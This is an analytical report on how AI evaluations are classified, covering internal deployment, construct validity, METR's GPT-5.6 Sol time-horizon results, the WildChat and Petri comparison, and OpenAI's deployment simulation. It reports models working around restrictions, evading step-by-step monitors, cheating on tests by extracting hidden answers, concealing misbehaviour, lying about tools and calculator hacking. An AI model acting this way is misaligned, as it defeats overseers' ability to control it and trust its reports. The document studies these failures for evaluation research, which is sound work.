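Companies use some models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release others. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. This practice may become more common. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and four expected public deployment.

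If deployment means public release, every evaluation of an internal-only model is pre-deployment, even if employees have used the model for a long time. Under NIST's definition, the same evaluation is post-deployment once the model is used for real work. Both definitions are valid, but a reader who assumes a different one from the evaluator's will misunderstand the result.

Researchers also disagree about what internal deployment is. A common definition, from Stix and colleagues, covers systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues deliberately define it by use instead. Their definition covers models that perform "privileged tasks" inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the company also sells those models. Internal deployment in this sense can continue alongside general release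 for years. This definition suits questions of risk better, because a model that helps to train its successor could still sabotage the work after the company puts it on sale. The exclusive definition is more convenient for a classification by timing, because it makes internal deployment a stage that ends when outsiders gain access.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations missed, but that appeared when some employees used a model internally under monitoring. The general-purpose model, trained to work alone for very long periods, persisted when it met obstacles and sometimes worked around restrictions that earlier models would have accepted. Controls that judged one action at a time were also inadequate, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to an outcome nobody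 would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can stop it. Then it replayed a small set of past internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

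The replay is only modest evidence that the new safeguards work. OpenAI gives no counts, and it notes that the model may not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed environment. The account is stronger evidence that internal use should be classified as a separate stage. The replay took place between two internal deployments, after the safeguards had changed and before any general release. Labelling it "pre-deployment" would leave out almost all of this.

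In early 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that evaluators should not organise all testing around release. METR thinks testing before release works well for products that mainly endanger their customers, such as cars and toys. But a powerful AI model could harm the public before it has any customers, if somebody steals it, an employee misuses it or it pursues goals that nobody intended. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, though it still considers tests before public release necessary. In 2026, models also reached real outside systems during tests, including an internal evaluation that OpenAI reported, so an evaluation can affect people outside the company even if it takes place before deployment.

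### Partial and irreversible releases

When a developer releases a model only to selected organisations, it is deployed for them but not yet for everyone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the possible strategies, and the line between before and after deployment falls in a different place for each. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers also continue detailed capability assessments during a limited deployment. These assessments come after the first users arrive but before the decision about wider access, and that decision is usually what matters to the people running them. Recording such an assessment as "during limited release" is more informative than classifying it as either before or after deployment.

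Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have a clear release date, but their developers have few of the usual options afterwards. A workshop attendee told Rao and colleagues that these models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". When monitoring reveals a problem with a hosted model, its developer can pause it, add a filter or limit access. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning or a corrected version, but the original copies remain in circulation, and there may be no central body that can see how people use them.

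When people can download a model, tests before release become more important, because they are the last that can lead the developer to withhold it. Tests without safeguards also become more relevant, because people can fine-tune the downloaded model and may remove its protections. After release, each modified copy has its own history of updates. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to retest after every change still makes sense, but it is unclear who would follow it.

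METR identifies training as an even earlier point of no return. A company can end the risks of selling a model or using it internally by stopping those activities. But once it has trained the model, somebody may steal the weights even if nobody uses them, so that risk remains for as long as the company keeps the weights without strong security.

### Whether timing is a dimension of its own

Whether a test came before release may matter only because it usually indicates who had access to the system, how realistic the conditions were and what anybody could still do about a bad result. A classification that recorded these facts directly might not need the date. There is some support for this view. When Rao and colleagues explain why pre-deployment evaluations are limited, they point mainly to controlled test environments and the variety of real use, which are matters of realism rather than timing.

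But the date is an unreliable guide to all three. Deployment simulation tests a model on real conversations before release, and a company can run an artificial benchmark on a live product. Outsiders sometimes get deeper access to unreleased safeguards than customers have to finished ones. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The ability to act depends as much on whether a model is hosted or open-weight as on when it is released. A classification that recorded only timing would therefore omit information that the sceptic is right to care about.

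These examples don't prove that timing adds anything once access, realism and the ability to act are known. Proving it would require a case in which all three are the same and the date still matters. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) suggests one when it argues that information about a deployed system's exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the beginning. Suppose two companies run identical products and keep the same kind of logs, but one starts logging at launch and the other six months later. Today they have the same access to their systems, the same real users and the same power to make changes, but only the first can tell whether failures became more common after launch.

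Timing also matters for forecasts. Williams and colleagues made their forecast for calculator hacking before they examined the later ChatGPT conversations, and it proved far too low. If they had calculated the same estimate from the same data after seeing those conversations, it would have been much weaker evidence of how well their method predicts.

A classification should therefore record timing separately, with more options than "before" and "after". An evaluator can name what was tested, the last event before the test (such as the addition of safeguards, the start of internal use, a limited or general release, or an update) and the safeguards that were active. This is harder to apply consistently than a two-way split. Anyone can look up a product's launch date, but usually only the company knows when its employees began to depend on a model, and Charnock and colleagues found no standard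 procedure for reporting on such use.

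## The property an evaluation claims to measure

Two evaluators can agree on a model's score and still disagree about what the test measured. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 school mathematics problems. One evaluator concludes that it can reason, and the other that it has seen many similar problems before. Anyone can check the score by repeating the test, but the evaluators disagree about the construct, which is the property that explains the score.

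One dimension of Burden and colleagues' survey is whether evaluators report only a system's benchmark score or claim that an underlying trait, such as weak arithmetic, explains it. People often conflate the two. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) cite the headlines about GPT-4 passing the bar exam and point out that practising law is different from passing the exam. They think this conflation benefits companies that sell AI, because it makes test results useful for marketing.

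### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy and media bias. *Measurement and Fairness* (Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, 2021) applied their methods to the fairness of algorithms. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to generative AI, using a framework adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The framework has four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements.

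Their main example is an attempt to measure how much a system's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers everything people might mean by demeaning text. To narrow it, the evaluators choose particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and write a definition. They also have to specify what to look for in the text. Researchers have identified linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, so the evaluators might decide to count the occurrences of each pattern and add them up. This gives them a systematized concept, which they have yet to turn into a working measurement.

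Next they build the instruments. They decide who will do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers), write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and set up a procedure for combining the counts. Then they apply these instruments to a sample of the system's replies and get a number, say 12 demeaning patterns per 1,000 replies. Different groups, annotators or replies could have produced a different number, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which choices affected it.

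Keeping the levels apart helps people see what they disagree about. Someone who objects that the list of patterns omits slurs is criticising the definition, while a bug that drops one pattern from the total is a problem with the instrument. Members of the affected groups can debate the definition without knowing any machine learning.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a vague concept to a measurement instrument. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, provide only high-level definitions, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is. They may have disagreed on whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

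### Evidence that a test measures its construct

An abstract concept has no answer key, so evaluators have to combine several kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds, four of which are especially helpful for working out what a benchmark measures.

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the important parts of a concept and nothing else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is poor evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

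A test has convergent validity if its results resemble those of another sound test of the same thing. For example, evaluators who used human annotators to count demeaning patterns could also train a classifier to count them, then compare the results.

Discriminant validity requires a test's results to differ from the results of tests that measure other things. If the counts of demeaning text closely matched the counts of hostile text in every reply, the annotators might just be picking out hostility. Wallach and colleagues cite a real failure of this kind, in which scores on mathematics benchmarks sometimes correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. That frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

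Predictive validity is the extent to which a test's results forecast something outside the test. If a coding test has predictive validity, a company's engineers should later accept code most often from the models that scored best.

None of these kinds of evidence is enough by itself. Two tests may agree because they share a fault, and a test may predict well for reasons unrelated to the construct its designers meant to measure. The evidence also holds only for a particular use, so Wallach and colleagues advise evaluators to check validity again whenever they use a test in a new context.

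### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks supply such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened those and kept 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers checked the 522 by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. In a check on 50 papers, the screening model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly kept papers, was 84%, so the model may have discarded some papers that belonged in the review.

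The reviewers treated each benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", their word for a construct. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. One reviewer coded each paper, a second matched the responses to a fixed list of options, and the first verified the matches.

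| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Treats the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

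If 78.2% of the papers give a definition and 47.8% of those definitions are contested, about 37% of all the papers have a contested definition and another 22% have none. Someone classifying benchmarks by their stated construct would therefore have no agreed definition for roughly three in five of them.

The figure for evidence of construct validity is fairly generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design better captured users' intentions. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, the obvious way to check for convergent validity.

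The percentages are inexact because they depend on reviewers' judgement, for example about whether a definition is contested. The team had 46 papers reviewed twice, and the average Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.524, so the reviewers reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This statistic works like Cohen's kappa but assumes that a reviewer who guessed would pick every option equally often. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and it stops in 2024, so it is weak evidence about the agent tests that developers now report.

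A benchmark can be sound for one construct and doubtful for another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. Its scores are weaker evidence of general logical reasoning, which people also use them to show. One reason is that the problems require reading comprehension, which the designers did not measure separately. Another is that models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data.

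### The main constructs

Most claims based on AI evaluations concern one of seven constructs.

| Construct | Question | What the evaluator counts or compares |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model or system do when well prompted and equipped? | Its best performance |
| Propensity | What does it tend to do under given conditions? | The rate of a behaviour across many situations |
| Safeguard strength | Do the protective measures hold? | Harmful output that attackers obtain despite them |
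| Uplift | How much more can people do with AI than without it? | People with access and people without |
| Robustness | Do changes that are irrelevant to the task affect behaviour? | Results on original and altered inputs |
| Fairness | Does the system treat demographic groups differently? | Results for different groups |
| Societal impact | How does AI change work, institutions or public life? | Social conditions with more AI use and with less |

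The distinction between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do) causes the most problems. A single success is evidence of a capability, unless it came from luck or a leaked answer. A propensity is defined only for a particular set of situations. For example, a model might lie in 1% of ordinary conversations and in 30% of conversations where telling the truth would lose it a reward, and neither figure is its true tendency to lie.

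AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, summarises a preprint that distinguishes capabilities from propensities mathematically. Capabilities are monotonic, meaning that more of a capability doesn't make a model worse at the tasks that need it. Propensities are non-monotonic, meaning that the best level lies between too little and too much, and depends on the task. For example, a model with too little caution makes reckless mistakes, while one with too much refuses reasonable requests. In the preprint, measuring propensities as well as capabilities improved predictions of whether models would succeed.

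Another preprint in the same newsletter treats both as dispositions, a philosophical term for how a thing would behave under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The preprint argues that current benchmarks and red teaming fail to measure dispositions because testers do not identify which features of the context cause the behaviour. This standard is demanding, but it explains why a rate of misbehaviour alone is hard to apply to a new setting.

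Safeguard strength is different from a propensity to refuse, though the two are easily confused. A model may refuse 99% of ordinary harmful requests and still have weak safeguards if one well-known jailbreak gets past them every time. Safeguards also include filters and account checks that aren't part of the model. Robustness usually refers to how well a model handles accidental variation, such as a reworded question or an unusual file format. Security researchers often also use the word for resistance to deliberate attack, which overlaps with safeguard strength.

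Uplift studies can also measure help with ordinary work, rather than with dangerous tasks as in the biology trial. According to AI Evaluation Digest, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial with 500 participants on common workplace tasks, and those with access to a leading model produced work of 25% higher quality on average and were 61% more productive. They gained most on structured analytical tasks and showed no significant gains on open-ended ones such as planning.

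Burden and colleagues define fairness as the extent to which a system treats demographic groups differently. By that definition, a health chatbot that recommends prostate checks only to men is less fair than one that recommends them to everyone. So besides measuring differences, an evaluator needs a moral or legal standard to decide which ones are acceptable. Evaluating societal impact requires a similar decision about which changes matter.

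### Danger and fitness

A regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" usually wants to know whether a model is dangerous, while a buyer usually wants to know whether it is fit for a job, so they may need different numbers from the same test. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks in finding and repairing security flaws, ten times each. It succeeds at least once on 40 tasks and all ten times on 12. The regulator should pay attention to the 40, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. A buyer who wants to leave the work to the model should care more about the 12.

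The regulator and the buyer also have reason to fear opposite errors. If the testers used poor prompts and the model could have completed 60 tasks with better ones, the regulator has underestimated a danger, while the buyer has only missed an opportunity. If expert testers got results that ordinary staff could never reproduce, the regulator has still learned something useful, but the buyer may waste a lot of money. The regulator therefore needs a test with expert prompting and few safeguards, and the buyer needs one in which its own employees use the finished product.

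Broad definitions obscure this difference. Carro and colleagues quote a definition of capability evaluations as assessing everything a system can do, whether planned, unplanned, emerging or dangerous. That definition covers both the regulator's test and the buyer's.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. To calculate a time horizon, METR finds out how long people take to complete a set of software tasks, records how often a model succeeds at each, and fits a curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

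METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the result depended heavily on cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

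| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The same behaviour can give different success rates depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards the four attempts that involved cheating.

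How a test scores cheating determines which property it measures. If cheating counts as failure, the test measures whether the model completes tasks within the rules. The 11.3 hours therefore combines a capability, being able to do the work, with a propensity, being willing to do it properly. If cheating counts as success, the test measures whether the model can pass by any means, including by breaking the test. A company that pays for finished software has no use for that figure, but it might be useful to someone worried about models evading controls.

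If METR discards the attempts in which Sol cheated, the result describes only the remaining attempts, which aren't a random sample. Discarding them also left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Another reasonable reading is that METR was interested in a single construct, the ability to do the work legitimately, and that cheating hides it. The scoring rules are then different guesses about missing data. Counting the cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have honestly solved any of the tasks it cheated on, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. Sampling error aside, the true value would lie somewhere between the two estimates. This fits METR's statement that none of the numbers is a robust measurement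 of Sol's capabilities. But the range runs from a day and a half of work to more than six weeks, which is little help to anyone who needs a figure.

METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions led to less cheating, the three estimates would presumably be closer together. METR judged the risk from Sol using the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than those estimates. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

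A similar problem arises when METR draws conclusions about propensities. It saw Sol cheat and learned of incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these tendencies were so visible, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse ones. If a future model showed far fewer of them, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that only deep access to a developer's internal systems could show whether a low rate of observed misbehaviour reflects good conduct or skilled concealment.

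Critics doubt that the time horizon measures what people use it to show, even when a model doesn't cheat. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, questions its content validity. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in that a program can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require the model to use scarce resources efficiently. Witkin concludes that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

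In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam questions the predictive validity of METR's time horizon. He argues that new data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Some of that gap may come from assumptions that the extrapolations add. Both objections apply mainly to using the horizon to predict what AI will do in a workplace, and much less to using it as a record of performance on METR's tasks.

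METR has expressed similar doubts about another measure. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, but warned that the index consists of easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Also in November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

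### WildChat and Petri

One test gave three different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Hannah Sheahan and Micah Carroll, 2026) reports that two tests designed for different purposes ranked models almost identically.

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. The OpenAI researchers took 10,000 of its prompts and had 15 models from four companies write new replies. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained misaligned behaviour, without being given a list of what counts. Petri, a tool developed by Anthropic, instead generates synthetic conversations with many turns, meant to draw out deception, resistance to human oversight and other high-stakes misbehaviour.

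Eleven models appeared in both the WildChat results and a set of published Petri results. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both. If there were no ties, the rankings differed only in that one model had moved two places.

The agreement is surprising given the material. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had two or fewer messages from the user, and in 3% the user only said hello. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but say they don't know which is correct. WildChat may pick up a broad safety signal that extends to high-stakes behaviour, so a model that is careful in small matters is also less likely to deceive its overseers. The more cautious explanation is that ordinary faults, such as hallucination and poor judgement about when to refuse, strongly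 influence Petri's overall score. Both tests would then mostly measure general quality and safety, and we could learn little from their agreement about rare, serious failures.

The tests have strong evidence of convergent validity but almost none of discriminant validity. Researchers could get some by recalculating the Petri ranking from deception, resistance to oversight and similar behaviour, leaving out the ordinary faults. If the new ranking still matched WildChat's, that would support a broad safety signal. If the match largely disappeared, the cautious explanation would be more plausible, as long as the narrower Petri score was stable. Rare behaviour produces noisy rankings, so researchers would have to run the narrower test twice and check that the results agreed.

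Another experiment would use a model deliberately trained to deceive its overseers but to behave well in ordinary chat. If Petri's overall score barely changed, it would be a poor measure of high-stakes behaviour. If the score became much worse while the WildChat result stayed good, that would show that Petri can detect something WildChat misses. That alone wouldn't rule out a broad safety signal, because high-stakes behaviour and behaviour in ordinary chat might still be correlated in models that nobody had trained to separate them.

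Some of the agreement may also arise because models improve over time. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time in both sets of results. If developers improve most aspects of their models with each release, almost any two measures of quality will rank old and new models in roughly the same order. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would be more informative. Some of the model names in the Petri results are also uncertain, because the researchers had to infer them from release dates.

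The judge is less of a concern, although it is an OpenAI model grading OpenAI's models among others. When the researchers repeated the WildChat ranking with a different judge, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order. This is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but the second judge also came from OpenAI, so any favouritism the two judges share would affect both rankings.

### Whether constructs have to come first

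The WildChat comparison is a good reason to establish what evaluations measure before classifying them. Sorting by stated purpose would put Petri under high-stakes misalignment and the WildChat test under everyday misbehaviour, but if the cautious explanation is right, their overall scores belong in the same class.

Benchmarks with the same label may define the property they claim to measure differently. Wallach and colleagues point out that benchmarks of mathematical reasoning start from different ideas of what it is. MATH refers to problem-solving abilities, while FrontierMath refers to what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Classifying both under "mathematical reasoning" would suggest that a good score on one is evidence of the ability the other is meant to measure, which would have to be demonstrated.

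AI Construct Lexis, which the newsletter AI Evaluation Digest announced in February 2026, maps constructs, instruments, behaviours and tasks. It is modelled on the Cognitive Atlas, a similar project for human cognition. The newsletter calls it a "nomological network", a psychology term for a web of expected relationships among constructs and things people can observe. A construct in such a network gets much of its meaning from these relationships. For example, "planning" might be linked to memory, several tests and certain kinds of failure, and researchers could revise the entry if those links turned out to be weak.

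Others start from the tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. Bean and colleagues also mention factor analysis, a statistical search for a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. It can show that two tests with different names overlap, but people still have to name the ability they share.

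The usual reply is that a test can be useful without a theory of what it measures. A developer who runs the same tests on every new version can investigate a sudden drop in scores without knowing whether the tests measure reasoning, memory or something else. WildChat gave fairly good estimates of how often several kinds of misbehaviour occur in real use, although nobody designed it to measure them. Sheahan and Carroll similarly consider Petri's overall score useful even if it doesn't isolate high-stakes behaviour.

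Wallach and colleagues address a blunter defence, that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They answer that this is no longer enough now that people use AI systems in more and more real settings. The defence is sound for a developer's regression test, where conditions stay much the same and a false alarm does little harm. It is weaker when somebody applies a score to new conditions, because without knowing why a test predicts well, nobody can tell when it will stop doing so. Forecasts based on WildChat, for example, were much worse for misbehaviour involving agents, which the dataset's short conversations hardly cover.

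Researchers can classify evaluations before they agree on every construct. They can record the construct as a claim made by a named evaluator, next to the task, the scoring rule and any evidence of validity, and enter "none claimed" where someone reports only a score. The entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would list software capability as the claimed construct, the three treatments of cheating as separate scoring rules, and METR's own judgement that none of them gave a robust measurement.

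## Where the test data come from

The source of the test data can change an evaluation's conclusion as well as its score. For example, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 on cyber safety with production data but not with synthetic data. The labels "real" and "synthetic", which evaluators often use for this contrast, cover at least seven sources, some of which are real in one respect and artificial in another.

### Seven sources

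In live operation, the evaluator measures a system while people use it, so the users, their requests and the tools are all real. For a representative sample of real traffic, the evaluator draws inputs at random from ordinary use and stores them, and can later give them to a different model. Evaluators can also select real traffic for difficulty. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are production requests that led a model to misbehave. Public chat logs, such as WildChat, are conversations with AI systems that anyone can download.

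Test data can also come from outside a product. Specialists write some tasks by hand, such as the problems in the AIME mathematics exam. A program can generate others from rules, for instance by putting random numbers into an arithmetic problem and computing the answer. In model-written scenarios, a language model writes the situation and often simulates the user and the tools too, as in Petri.

Researchers can also have one model check another's writing. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses 500 transcripts in which AI agents do something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each transcript from a description of the setting, the task and the bad objective. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether it looked realistic, and the pipeline revised it until it passed a threshold.

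Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eval Factsheets* that data from real use resemble the situations people care about but raise privacy concerns and may be unrepresentative. Generated data offer unlimited quantity and precise control. Experts write good, difficult examples, but hiring them is considerably expensive.

### Provenance, selection and surroundings

Calling test data "real" or "synthetic" combines three separate questions: who produced the input, how the evaluator selected it, and whether the tools, memory and users the model interacts with are real.

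How test prompts are selected can matter more than where they come from. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts on graphic violence. In ordinary ChatGPT use, Williams and colleagues found disallowed depictions of violence in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies. The first rate is about 1,200 times the second. Real users wrote the inputs in both cases, so most of the gap presumably comes from selection. The 16.9% figure helps show whether a new model still fails where earlier ones did, but it would be far too high as an estimate of how often users see such content.

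A test can also present a real request in an artificial environment. In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. A tester who replays a real conversation without a working browser can't observe this behavior, even if they sampled the conversation carefully.

| Source | Who produced the input | How the evaluator selected it | Surroundings |
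|---|---|---|---|
| Live operation | Users | As it arrives, or a sample | Real |
| Representative sample of traffic | Users | At random | Reconstructed |
| Traffic selected for difficulty | Users | Because a model failed on it | Reconstructed |
| Public chat logs | Users whose chats are public | At random or by topic | Reconstructed or missing |
| Expert-written tasks | Specialists | To cover a skill or danger | Built for the test |
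| Procedurally generated tasks | A program | By the program's rules | Built for the test |
| Model-written scenarios | A language model | To fit a description | Simulated by a model |

The table shows the usual answers, and evaluators can combine them in other ways. For example, a tester could give expert-written questions to a live product or have a model rewrite real requests to remove personal details.

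### Deployment simulation step by step

Deployment simulation combines genuine inputs and random selection with reconstructed surroundings. Williams and colleagues divide it into five steps.

1. The evaluators draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
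2. The candidate model writes a new reply to each prefix in an environment that resembles the product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The evaluators add any new kinds to their list, fix a grading prompt for each kind and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

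The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation doesn't show how users would respond to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. Graders based on GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were kinds of misalignment or evaluation awareness, such as lying about tools.

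The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, which exist for nine of the categories. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

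Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. None of the models had given an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. It's fair to count these as misses, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse. But without them, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10, so the simulation's advantage is much smaller.

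The simulation also forecasts how often a behaviour will occur. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, so if a behaviour's true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

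The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. ChatGPT fabricates facts far more often than it helps extremists, whichever model it runs on. Calculated from the rates Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a prediction that simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

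Their formal test gave a similar result. The simulation's forecasts were better than assuming no change from last time's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time. An earlier version of the analysis gave 0.20, but it used a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts (74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7), which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

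The simulation also beat rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The averages conceal some very good and very bad forecasts. These rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
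|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which an assumption of no change would have missed. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, while using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would have underestimated it by a factor of only about three.

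Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation did better where rates changed most. In eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. This is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody can tell before release which categories will change this much, so a developer can't decide in advance when to trust the simulation over the old rate.

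Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misalignment in ChatGPT that the researchers knew of in the period, so the audit in the third step had less to find. The audit would have found it before release, which shows that the method can work, but one case is little evidence of how often it would miss something.

### Errors from the simulated environment

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation differs from the product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's. If GPT-5.4 misbehaves at a different rate in the simulation of its own deployment than in the deployment itself, the difference must come from the environment, because the conversations come from the same traffic. If its rate in the simulation differs between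 the two sets of prefixes, that difference comes from the conversations.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since addressed this difference but haven't yet reported new blind forecasts that would show how much that helped.

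Agents present a harder problem. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and databases, and evaluators usually can't restore all of these to their earlier state. They also can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, because it could do the damage they want to forecast.

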